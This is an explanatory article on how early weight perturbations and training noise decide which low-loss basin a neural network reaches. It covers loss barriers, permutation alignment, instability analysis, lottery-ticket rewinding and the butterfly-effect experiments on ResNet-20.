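# How small weight changes early in training alter where a neural network ends up

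## What is a basin, and how can we tell whether two networks share one?

Suppose we train two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, but slightly change one copy's weights at the start. The copies often end up in separate regions of low loss, while the same change made later in training usually has no such effect. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) showed this in image classifiers, where changing a single weight at the start was enough.

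### How a network trains

A neural network uses a long series of simple arithmetic steps to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this research, has about 270,000 weights, while large language models have billions. A complete set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. "Where a network ends up" means the point that training reaches.

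The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. With ten labels, an even spread of probability gives a loss of 2.30, and near-certainty in the right label gives a loss close to zero. Researchers also report the error, the share of examples the network gets wrong. Every point in weight space has a loss, so people speak of a loss landscape with high and low ground.

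Training starts from randomly drawn weights, called the initialization. Gradient descent then computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest, moves the weights a short way in that direction, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of each move. Computing the direction from the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. This version is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Many runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. The standard ResNet-20 run of Kwok and colleagues took 25,000 steps with 128 images in each batch, and warm-up lasted for the first 2% of the steps.

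A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, usually the initial weights and the order of the data. Training noise is all the randomness during training, which comes from the data order, data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the images), dropout (switching off random neurons for a step) and small rounding differences in the hardware.

### The loss barrier

Take two trained networks with weights w1 and w2. Mixing them weight by weight, in proportions a and 1 − a, gives a third set of weights, and as a runs from 0 to 1 the mixtures trace the straight line from w2 to w1. Each point on the line is a working network, so one can run it on the data and record its loss L. The loss barrier is the largest rise along the way:

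barrier = max over a in (0,1) of [ L(a·w1 + (1−a)·w2) − a·L(w1) − (1−a)·L(w2) ]

The two subtracted terms give the loss we would expect at each point if it changed evenly from one network to the other. Suppose two good classifiers have losses of 0.10 and 0.14, but averaging their weights gives a poor classifier with a loss of 1.32. The expected loss at the midpoint is 0.12, so the rise there is 1.20. If the rise is largest at the midpoint, the barrier is 1.20.

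The peak usually lies near the midpoint, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) note in *BUMP*, but it can lie elsewhere, so researchers sample points along the whole line. Kwok and colleagues evaluated 11 evenly spaced points, and Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) used 30 in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.

A barrier close to zero is usually called linear mode connectivity, a term that appears in the title of that second paper. A "mode" is a solution that training has found. Frankle and colleagues measured barriers in error rather than loss and counted anything under 2 percentage points as zero, to allow for measurement noise. They also subtracted the plain average of the two ends from the highest value on the path, a choice that matters only when the ends differ. If the loss climbed evenly from 0.10 to 0.14, their version would give a barrier of 0.02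 and the formula above would give zero.

A barrier measures only the worst point on the line between two networks, so it can miss improvements elsewhere. Kiss and colleagues trained pairs of very wide ResNet-20s independently, reordered the neurons of one to match the other (a step explained below), and moved each network a tenth of the way towards its partner. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. The gain is small, but it shows that accuracy between two such networks does not simply dip or stay flat.

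### What a zero barrier shows

Here, a basin is a region of low loss in which a straight line can join two trained networks without a rise in loss. The word evokes a bowl, which is convex. This means that on the line between any two of its points, the loss never exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at those points, which is what the barrier formula subtracts. A barrier clearly above zero therefore proves that two networks are not in the same convex region.

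Two networks in the same convex basin must have a zero barrier between them, but a zero barrier does not prove that they share one. The barrier is measured only along the straight line between the networks, and the loss may rise just to the side of that line. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they need extra assumptions to get from a zero barrier to a shared convex basin.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, complained that the literature used "basin" loosely. They defined it more strictly as a convex set of weights in which the loss stays close to its average, and outside which the loss rises. They applied this definition to networks that had first trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and then continued on a new set of images. Two such networks shared a basin in which the test error averaged 21.1% and deviated from that average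 by about 0.4 percentage points. Pairs that trained on the new images from random weights did not meet the definition at any reasonable tolerance. Clear barriers separated the two networks even when both had started from the same random weights.

The test uses a straight line because curved paths of low loss connect almost any two trained networks. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) connected networks trained from different initializations with a chain of points. They then moved each point downhill, at right angles to the chain, and added points where the loss between neighbours was still high. The training loss along the final path was essentially the same as at its ends. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) independently found paths of nearly constant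 accuracy with only one bend.

Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, then tested whether the result held when networks were trained differently. They trained one reference network and six variants, each with one change: a batch of 4,000 images instead of 100, a different optimizer, a different learning-rate schedule, weaker regularization, a more spread-out initialization, or no data augmentation. They found a high-accuracy path between the reference and every variant. A test that allowed curved paths would therefore pass nearly any pair of networks, and it could not distinguish copies that diverged after a small early weight change from copies that stayed together after a late one.

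Draxler and colleagues concluded that minima look more like points on one connected low-loss surface than like the floors of distinct valleys. Two networks can therefore be in separate basins because loss is high along the straight line between them, even if it isn't high all around them. In the one-bend paths, loss is nearly flat along the straight line from the network at the bend to each end, but there is a barrier on the straight line between the ends. So network A can share a basin with B, and B with C, without A sharing one with C, which means that basin sharing does not sort all networks into separate groups.

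Other papers use the word differently. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*, a 2026 paper on networks that solve physical equations, reports a high barrier on the straight line between two solutions but a flat curved path connecting them. It places both solutions in "the same basin" because of the curved path, whereas the straight-line test would put them in different basins. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a basin around a single model, without comparing it to a second, as the neighbourhood in which random noise added to the weights barely changes the model's benchmark score.

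### Relabelled neurons

Two networks can compute the same function and have a large barrier between them. A small example uses networks with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its input weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The output is the sum of the values the two neurons pass on, each multiplied by its own output weight.

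| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Second, with the neurons swapped | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Equal mixture | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The second network is the first with its neurons listed in the other order, so both compute the same function. If the task is to return x, both do it perfectly, but averaging their weights gives a network that returns zero for every input. With squared error on the inputs 1 and −1, the two original networks have a loss of 0 and the averaged network has a loss of 1, so the barrier between them is 1.

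Reordering the neurons in a layer, and the next layer's incoming weights to match, leaves a network's output unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry, and it holds in networks of any size. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, and *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that the total for a network is the product of the numbers for its layers. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives the total for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons as 10 to the power 3,498. Two independent runs therefore have essentially no chance of reaching the same ordering.

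In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that nearly all the barriers between networks trained by SGD come from differences in how their neurons are ordered. For most pairs, some reordering of one network's neurons would make the loss flat along the straight line to the other. Testing this requires permutation alignment, a search for the right reordering. One method from Ainsworth and colleagues feeds both networks the same data and pairs up neurons that respond alike. Another uses only the weights, looking for the ordering that brings the two sets closest together. Finding the best ordering for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general, so this method improves the ordering one layer at a time until it stops changing, which takes seconds to minutes.

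The evidence for the conjecture depends heavily on width, the number of neurons per layer. Ainsworth and colleagues were the first to remove the barrier between two independently trained ResNets, but Kiss and colleagues point out that this took networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard design. They found that large barriers remain after alignment at standard and double width. Part of the remaining barrier arises because averaging distorts the typical size of the signals inside the mixed network. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) corrected for this distortion and cut the barrier between aligned ResNet-50s, a larger design trained on ImageNet, from 76% to 20%.

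Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, so the conjecture can hold only for the kind of solution SGD tends to find. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) observed in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that the existing evidence concerned pairs of networks, and did not show that one reordering of a network would connect it to many others at once.

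Copies that start from identical weights have their neurons in the same order, so relabelling is a less obvious explanation for a barrier between them than for one between independent runs. It is still possible, because after a nudge the first neuron in one copy could come to compute what the second computes in the other. If aligning the neurons removes the barrier, the copies differed mostly in labelling. If the barrier survives, either the functions differ or the alignment search missed the right ordering, so Kwok and colleagues treat a barrier measured after alignment as an upper bound.

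### Other yardsticks

Weight distance is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights, found by squaring the difference in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. It is easy to compute, but by itself it is weak evidence of whether two networks share a basin. The two networks in the table above are 4 units apart and compute the same function. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of pre-trained ResNet-50s that finished about 39 units apart with a barrier of 0.00.

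Churn is the share of inputs on which two trained networks give different predictions. It can't be determined from accuracy alone, since two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may agree on every input or disagree on as many as 20% of them. Draxler and colleagues trained ResNets and DenseNets independently and found that the sets of images the networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%. Two networks can share a basin, with no barrier between them, and still differ on individual examples.

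Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares internal representations, the signals that a layer produces. For each network, it tabulates how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of inputs, then measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for a perfect match. In one early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues found a CKA of 0.82 between two networks that had started from the same pre-trained weights, and 0.01 between two that had started from random ones. Some papers report the angular version, where 0 means identical and larger values mean less similar. Reordering the neurons doesn't change CKA, so a low score is good evidence that two networks differ in more than the order of their neurons, but a high score does not show that they share a basin.

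### Basins and basins of attraction

A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which a given training procedure reaches the same outcome. This differs from the kind of basin that two finished networks can share, which depends only on the loss landscape. A basin of attraction also depends on the training procedure, so a different learning rate or data order can change its borders, which may be extremely intricate, even fractal.

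Just after an early nudge, two copies of a network can have nearly identical weights and a negligible barrier between them, yet lie in different basins of attraction. The barrier appears only as training continues. Mapping a basin of attraction in full would take a complete training run from every starting point, so researchers sample instead. They nudge a copy of a network, train both the original and the copy to the end, and measure the barrier between them.

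## When does ordinary training noise stop changing the final basin?

In the first experiments on this question, Frankle and colleagues relied on the noise already present in ordinary training rather than on deliberate weight changes. They measured how far into a run that noise could still send two copies of a network to different basins. Their procedure, called instability analysis, is a spawning experiment, in which researchers train one network to a chosen step, copy it, train the copies differently from there and compare the results. The design is now common enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the general type a "forked-run experiment".

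### Instability analysis

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a network from random weights for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each its own data order and data augmentation.
4. Measure the error barrier between the two finished copies.
5. Repeat for many values of k, starting from zero.

Frankle and colleagues called the network at step k stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has 10,000 test images, so 2 points means 200 extra mistakes at the worst place on the line. They averaged each measurement over nine pairs of copies, from three initializations.

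The noise in this test continues at every step after the network is copied, so a network is stable only if its copies reach the same basin despite all of that noise. Kwok and colleagues later replaced the noise with a single controlled perturbation, which shows the effect of a change at one moment in training.

When k is zero, the copies share only their initial weights. Four of the five standard networks failed the test at that point, with the error between the two copies rising to the level of random guessing. LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, passed, with the error rising by less than one point. The other four became stable later, at the points below, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

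| Network and data | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | step 0 | 0% | untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

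These times are based on error on the test images. On the training images, the results were the same for the three smaller networks, but the two ImageNet networks had slightly higher barriers at every k. By this measure, ResNet-50 became stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point that Frankle and colleagues tried. Training reduces the loss on the training images, so those images are more relevant to claims about the landscape the network descends. It is safe to say that the CIFAR-10 networks become stable early in training, but "early" applies only loosely to the ImageNet networks.

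Copies made at a later step have fewer steps left in which to move apart, so the barrier might shrink with k even if the network's state didn't matter. Copies made after the last step, for example, are identical. Frankle and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every pair of copies for a full run after the split, whatever the value of k, and restarting the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so shorter remaining training doesn't explain the result on CIFAR-10. Frankle and colleagues did not report the same control for the ImageNet networks, where the stable point comes later and the remaining run is a smaller share of the total.

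The CIFAR-10 networks were also not close to fully trained when they became stable. ResNet-20 still got a quarter of the test images wrong, and both it and VGG-16 were closer to their initial weights than to their final ones. The ImageNet networks were further along and already closer to their final weights.

Copies that share a basin can also end up far apart within it. Two ResNet-20 copies split at step 2,000 finished more than half as far apart as the network travels in an entire run, and the same held for VGG-16 split at step 1,000. Yet in each pair, every weighted average of the two copies' weights was about as accurate as the copies themselves. Frankle and colleagues also compared copies at each epoch and found that those that ended in the same basin generally had no barrier between them at any epoch, while the barrier between copies split at initialization grew quickly during training.

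### Lottery tickets and the first few hundred steps

Frankle and colleagues developed this test partly to explain why a method of pruning, or removing weights from a network, worked in small networks but failed in larger ones. In 2019 Frankle and Carbin had proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialized network contains a sparse subnetwork that could train alone and still match the full network's accuracy. To find such a subnetwork, they trained the full network, removed the weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest to their initial values, and repeated the process.

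The remedy was rewinding, which means resetting the surviving weights to their values at some step after the start of training. A ResNet-20 subnetwork with 16.8% of its weights left failed the stability test when rewound to step 0, and ended up 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. When rewound to step 500, less than 1% of the way through training, it passed the test and matched the full network's accuracy. In the other networks, stability and full accuracy also appeared at about the same rewinding point, which was step 1,000 for VGG-16, epoch 5 for ResNet-50 and epoch 6 for Inception-v3.

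This is a second reason to think that something important happens very early, since here the early steps determine accuracy as well as where the network ends up. But the subnetworks became stable earlier than the full networks. At step 500, copies of the full ResNet-20 still went to different basins, and on ImageNet the full networks became stable long after the subnetworks did. Choosing which weights to keep also requires repeated full training runs, so a rewound subnetwork contains information from the end of training as well as from step k. The link between stability and accuracy appears only at high sparsity. When more than 80% of ResNet-20's weights remain, even randomly chosen subnetworks reach full accuracy.

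Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, used these subnetworks to test how precise the early weights have to be. They rewound ResNet-20 subnetworks to step 500 or 2,000, added random noise to the weights, and trained them to the end. They measured the noise in units of σ, the spread of each layer's weights at initialization, so noise of 1σ is as large as the original random weights.

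At step 500, the subnetworks tolerated noise of between 0.5σ and 1σ. With more noise than that, they did no better than subnetworks rewound to step 0. At step 2,000, they were robust up to 1σ, and even 2σ left some of the benefit intact. Tolerance to weight noise grew over the same period in which the full network became stable to training noise. However, the experiment measured accuracy, and a noisy copy could reach the same accuracy in a different basin. The results show how much noise the early weights can take before the subnetwork trains worse, which is far more than the change needed to send a network to a different basin at the start of training.

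Across all the types of disturbance tested, larger changes to the weights went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.67 at step 500 and −0.73 at step 2,000. But size did not fully explain the loss of accuracy. When the signs of the weights from one step were combined with the magnitudes from another, changes of roughly equal size led to very different accuracies. Shuffling the weights within each layer removed the benefit of the early steps entirely. The early steps therefore produce a specific arrangement of weights that random draws with the same overall statistics would not reproduce.

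What the network trains on affects how long this takes. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos replaced the first steps with training on other tasks. Training on random labels for up to ten epochs gave no benefit. Training to predict how far an image had been rotated, which needs no human labels, put the network in a good state, but it took 40 epochs, compared with 1.25 for ordinary training.

Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) found in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* that training on the right data can also produce a good rewinding point sooner. ResNet-20 needed 400 steps to reach one when trained on the full CIFAR-10 set, but only 200 when trained on just the easiest images. Rewinding points also worked better when more of the individual training examples had no barrier between copies of the full network. This helps explain how a subnetwork can succeed at step 400 while the full network is still unstable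 by the average measure, since the barrier may already be gone for many examples, though not for all.

### The tangent kernel

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, repeated the spawning experiment while tracking several other properties of the network. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, they concluded that the basin was set within the first 2 to 3 epochs of a 200-epoch run, although in some of their plots the barrier disappears nearer to epoch five. This roughly agrees with the ResNet-20 result of Frankle and colleagues, where step 2,000 is about five epochs. Fort and colleagues saw similar patterns in a wider ResNet and a simple convolutional network.

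The property that followed the barrier most closely was the speed at which the network's tangent kernel changed. To define it, let J(x) be the list of numbers that give how much the network's output for image x would change if each weight increased slightly. The tangent kernel compares these lists for two images:

κ(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ

The kernel gives, to a first approximation, how much a gradient step that corrects the output for image x′ also moves the output for image x. In a linear model with output w·x, J(x) is just x and the kernel is x·x′, which doesn't depend on the weights, so training can't change it. In a neural network, J(x) depends on the weights, so the kernel changes as training updates them.

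Fort and colleagues computed the kernel over a set of images at two moments 0.4 epochs apart, measured how much it had changed, ignoring overall scale, and divided by the time between them. This kernel velocity, as they called it, was high at the start and fell along with the barrier. Once the barrier had gone, the velocity settled at a low but nonzero value. Learning rates usually drop during training, which could have slowed the kernel on its own, so they repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and saw the same pattern.

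There is a mathematical reason to expect some connection. If the kernel stopped changing because the network's outputs had become a linear function of its weights, the loss would be convex in the weights, because cross-entropy is convex in the outputs. No barrier could then arise between any two copies. To test how close real networks come to this, Fort and colleagues trained a network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, and continued training the approximation. Switching after 3 or 4 epochs gave a final error at most a third of that from switching at initialization. But the linear version didn't do as well as a full normal run until they delayed the switch to between 30 and 90 epochs.

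So the network keeps changing in useful ways long after its basin is settled, and the convexity argument holds only approximately. The argument fits the data better when ordinary training uses a very low learning rate. Such training beat linearized training only if the switch came in the first few epochs, and this advantage disappeared at about the same time as the barrier.

This evidence is correlational. Fort and colleagues did not slow the kernel's change early in training, or speed it up later, to see whether the barrier also changed. Many other things change quickly in those epochs. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos recorded very large gradients in the first ten steps of training ResNet-20, after which accuracy rose to 55% by the end of the first epoch and nearly 80% by step 2,000. Any two of these curves would correlate. The kernel's rapid change could make the basin sensitive to noise, or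 both could depend on something else, such as how quickly the network is learning its first features.

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, scored each training image by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label early in training, averaged over several runs. They then measured barriers separately for low-scoring (easy) and high-scoring (hard) images. The barrier for easy images disappeared even when the copies split very early, while the barrier for hard images lasted until much later splits. The part of the kernel that covers the hard images also changed faster throughout training. The barrier and the speed of kernel change therefore go together across groups of images as well as over time, which makes coincidence less likely, though this evidence is also observational.

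Another result counts against a simple explanation based on convexity. Work by Yunis and colleagues from 2022, which forms a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), confirmed that several runs with a shared beginning end in a region where the loss is low at every mixture of their weights, as well as along the lines between pairs. But simple measures of convexity taken during training showed no obvious transition in the local shape of the loss at the stable point, the step after which copies would end up in that region.

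It is also unclear how much more alike the copies behave once the basin is settled. Fort and colleagues found that copies split later in training disagreed on fewer test images, and that copies in the same basin disagreed less than copies in separate basins. In the unpruned networks of Frankle and colleagues, the number of images on which two copies disagreed stayed about the same for most split times k, and did not drop when the barrier between the copies vanished. The differences between the two set-ups don't obviously explain why the results conflict, so a stable basin is not a good reason to assume that copies will disagree on few images.

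### Why the stable point moves

The original experiments used a few image classifiers, nearly all trained with SGD and momentum (a running average of past gradients). Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues looked for what makes a network unstable in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023). They always split the copies at initialization, gave them different training noise, and changed one feature at a time.

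The choice of optimizer had a large effect. In an eight-layer network with no nonlinear operations, the barrier was 0.06 percentage points with SGD and about 74 with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Such a network can only compute a linear function of its input, but its loss is still non-convex because its layers are multiplied together. This non-convexity evidently led to a large barrier only with Adam.

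Learning-rate warm-up over the first 5% of training cut the test barrier from 2.86 points to 0.23 in a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with Adam at a high learning rate. Since warm-up alters only the start of the run, this fits the view that the early steps determine the final basin.

Architecture and data also affected stability. Altıntaş and colleagues compared two types of layer that process small patches of an image. Copies with separate weights for every patch stayed well connected, while copies that reused the same weights across patches, as convolutional networks do, were less well connected. Harder datasets also gave larger barriers. LeNet's stability from step 0 therefore reflects an easy task and a small network, and a different optimizer or dataset can make the stable point earlier or later.

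All these experiments gave both copies the same training images. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, held the training noise fixed and changed the data. They split the training set into two random halves and trained two copies from the same initial weights, one on each half. Both copies received images of the same classes in the same order. With small batches of 32 images, the deeper networks had clear barriers or large drops in accuracy between the copies, while networks with one hidden layer stayed connected.

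Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the data between the halves. But random halves of one dataset have nearly the same distribution, and giving each copy different images at each training step is much like ordinary noise from data order. Their test with uneven classes is better evidence that the data itself has an effect. ResNets trained on balanced halves stayed connected even with different training noise, but barriers appeared when one half had 20% of the images from the first five classes and 80% from the other five, and the other half had the reverse.

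Larger batches or lower learning rates brought the copies back together. Hepburn and colleagues explain this with a formula for the scale of the noise in SGD:

g = ε (N/B − 1)

Here ε is the learning rate, N the number of training images and B the batch size. For 25,000 images and a learning rate of 0.001, g is about 0.78 with batches of 32 and about 0.023 with batches of 1,024. On this view, different data only add to the noise in each gradient, and anything that averages out the noise keeps the copies together. But Altıntaş and colleagues found that batch size made no significant difference in their small networks, so the formula does not predict stability in every case.

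Hepburn and colleagues split all their copies at initialization, so their results don't show whether a network needs a longer or shorter shared start to withstand different data than to withstand a different order of the same data. They also found that test loss can hide a barrier. In a network with three hidden layers that had overfitted CIFAR-10, the test loss showed no barrier, yet accuracy between the copies fell by about 16 points. In pairs that started from different random weights, the training loss had a clear barrier where the test loss was flat. The average of two overfitted networks was less confident in its wrong answers, which lowered the test loss and hid the barrier. Frankle and colleagues measured error rather than loss, so their results would have shown such a drop in accuracy.

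The timing of the split may still matter after the loss barrier disappears. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the splitting experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the much deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. As in earlier experiments, the loss barrier shrank quickly as the split came later. They also measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, along the line between the copies. Sharpness was higher between the copies than at either end, and this rise persisted for later splits than the loss barrier did.

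The bump matters because noisy training tends to drift towards flatter regions even where the loss is level. Random steps raise the loss more on average in a steep-sided valley than in a wide one, so the noise acts like a force away from sharp regions. Di Carlo and colleagues observed this drift directly by placing networks on curved low-loss paths between independently trained solutions and letting SGD move them only along the path. The networks moved back towards the ends, and did so faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. The researchers did not run this test on the straight lines between copies with a shared start. If the same force acts there, copies that pass the 2% test could still be confined to separate parts of one basin, and which part each copy ends up in would be settled later than the basin itself.

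## How small a change to the weights is enough to change the final basin?

When training noise sends two copies of a network to different basins, the cause could be the network's state when the copies split or the amount of noise after the split. Kwok and colleagues separated these two causes by removing all the noise and changing the weights once, at a chosen step and by a chosen amount. They named their finding the butterfly effect, after the idea in chaos theory that a butterfly's wingbeat could alter the weather weeks later.

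### One perturbation, no noise

If the data order, the augmentation and the hardware rounding are all fixed, training is deterministic, and the starting weights alone determine the final ones. Any difference between two finished copies must then come from the deliberate change. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the starting weights, either random or pre-trained.
2. Train the network to step t.
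3. Make two copies and add a perturbation to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, augmentation and other random choices.
5. Measure how much the two finished networks differ.

As a check, Kwok and colleagues ran the procedure without a perturbation and got two identical networks. They compared trained networks by weight distance, the barrier in training loss before and after permutation alignment, and the angular version of CKA.

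They set the size of each perturbation relative to the weights at initialization:

perturbation = σ · √V · d / ‖d‖

Here d is the direction of the change and ‖d‖ is the length of d. V is the sum of the variances of the distributions that supply the initial weights, so √V is the typical length of the initial weight vector. With σ = 0.01, the perturbation is 1% of that length. The reference length is √V at every step, so a 10% perturbation halfway through training is 10% of the typical initial length, whatever size the weights are by then.

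The experiments used two kinds of perturbation, which differ in direction. A batch perturbation follows the gradient of the loss on a freshly drawn batch. It is equivalent to one extra training step, except that σ, rather than the learning rate, sets its length. It therefore moves the network in a direction that ordinary training noise might also move it. A Gaussian perturbation adds an independent random number to each weight, with variance 2/n in a layer whose neurons have n inputs each, which matches the spread of that layer's initial weights. It favours no direction that matters for the task.

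### Results for ResNet-20

The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, trained with SGD. Judging by the labels and fractions Kwok and colleagues give, their version was twice as wide as the standard one and had about a million weights instead of 270,000. It finished with a test accuracy of 89% and a training loss of 0.13. They perturbed it at steps 0, 125, 500, 2,500 and 12,500 of 25,000, and averaged each result over three runs.

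At step 0, a batch perturbation of 0.01% was enough to produce a large barrier. The final barrier after a change at step 0 was roughly 2, averaged over all perturbation sizes. Adding the loss of the finished networks to this barrier gives a loss for the mixture close to 2.30, the same as assigning equal probability to each of the ten labels. The barrier was negligible right after the perturbation and grew during training.

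They also kept σ at 0.01% and perturbed fewer and fewer weights, down to a single one out of about a million, and a barrier still appeared. In a layer where each neuron has 288 inputs, the initial weights have a standard deviation of √(2/288), or about 0.083, so a 0.01% change moves a weight by about 0.000008. Kwok and colleagues note that this is well below the differences that hardware rounding causes. Their detailed plots of this test come from a variant trained with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

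By step 125, or 0.5% of training, the same perturbations led to much smaller barriers. The network had by then seen 16,000 images, about a third of the training set, and its learning rate was still warming up. In a poster on the work, Kwok and colleagues say that sensitivity to small perturbations drops rapidly within the first 2% of training. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% produced a barrier. The smallest perturbation that produced a barrier therefore grew at least a thousandfold. The experiment perturbed networks at only five times, so it does not show whether the drop between steps 0 and 125 was gradual or sudden.

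At the start of training, the direction of the change made little difference, and Gaussian and batch perturbations both led to high barriers. Later in training, Gaussian perturbations had less effect than batch perturbations of the same size. Kwok and colleagues infer that early sensitivity depends mainly on the network's state. They also warn that findings about late training from experiments with training noise may not apply to other kinds of perturbation.

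Which layers were perturbed also made little difference. The main experiments left out the biases and the weights of the normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, because these start at fixed values and so have no initial spread by which to scale a perturbation. When the researchers perturbed only the normalization layers, they saw similar trends, except that the smallest perturbations at initialization gave higher barriers than somewhat larger ones. They attributed this to numerical error.

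### Why ordinary noise matters for longer

These times look earlier than those from experiments with continuous noise, where Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-20 became stable 3% of the way through training. The gap is larger in steps than in percentages, because the runs differ in length. In the run of Kwok and colleagues, 2% of training is step 500, while 3% of the run of Frankle and colleagues is step 2,000, which is four times as many batches of the same size.

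The gap arises mainly because the two experiments disturb the network by different amounts. A perturbation pushes one copy once, whereas training noise pushes both copies at every remaining step. Kwok and colleagues scaled a batch perturbation to the size of the noise in one ordinary step at time t, then compared the resulting barriers with those between copies that had different noise from t onwards. The single perturbation gave lower barriers. One step's worth of noise can therefore leave the copies in the same basin at a point where thousands of further noisy steps would still send them to different ones.

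Kwok and colleagues had expected this, and treat their results as a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training. The expectation is reasonable but unproven, since later noise could in principle undo an early change. They checked it in one set-up, ResNet-20 with weight decay.

The training recipes also differed. Frankle and colleagues trained their standard ResNet-20 at the full learning rate from the first step, while Kwok and colleagues increased the rate gradually at the start (warm-up). Warm-up makes networks less sensitive to small weight changes, so the ResNet-20 in the earlier experiment probably became stable later than it would have with warm-up.

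Whether a network is stable therefore depends on the kind of change. By halfway through training, the order of the data has long since stopped affecting which basin a ResNet-20 ends up in, but deliberately perturbing its weights by 10% can still change the basin.

### Are the two networks really different?

The original and perturbed copies are about equally accurate, so an early perturbation might only reorder the neurons. In the 2024 workshop version of the study, Kwok and colleagues conjectured that a network's sensitivity is related to how easily it is permuted relative to another network.

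In the full study, Kwok and colleagues aligned pairs of networks with the weight-based method of Ainsworth and colleagues, but this did not lower the barriers between the networks. The method moved more neurons in pairs with higher barriers, though the correlation was weak.

They acknowledge that a better alignment method that uses more computation might succeed, but they think this is unlikely. The method they used removed none of the barrier here, although it usually removes part of the barrier between networks with different initial weights, even where other methods remove more.

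There are reasons for more caution. At first, the method removed barriers only in very wide networks, and Kiss and colleagues add that these networks also used layer normalization. The network Kwok and colleagues used had layer normalization but was much narrower. The two copies also share their initial weights, and traces of these may survive to the end of training. A method that minimizes weight distance could then favour leaving a neuron where it is, even if its role has changed. The method did move neurons in the pairs that diverged most, so this bias cannot have blocked it entirely.

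Stronger matching methods now exist. Kiss and colleagues credit Theus and colleagues (2025) with finding the first straight low-loss path between separately trained transformers, the design behind most language models. Their method uses a broader class of symmetries that includes reordering. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses the older weight-based match only as the starting point for a further search. The obvious next test would be to run such a method on the butterfly pairs.

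Better evidence comes from angular CKA, a distance between representations that is zero when two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. Kwok and colleagues computed it between the outputs of the last block of layers in each copy, using 1,000 images. The representations were less similar when the perturbation was earlier or larger, and when the barrier between the copies was higher.

Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the original and perturbed networks and found that the average was more accurate when the networks' representations were less alike, so the two networks must have made some different mistakes. The gain was small, about one percentage point. Pairs with no barrier between them also had somewhat different representations, so by this measure the difference between a shared basin and separate ones is a matter of degree.

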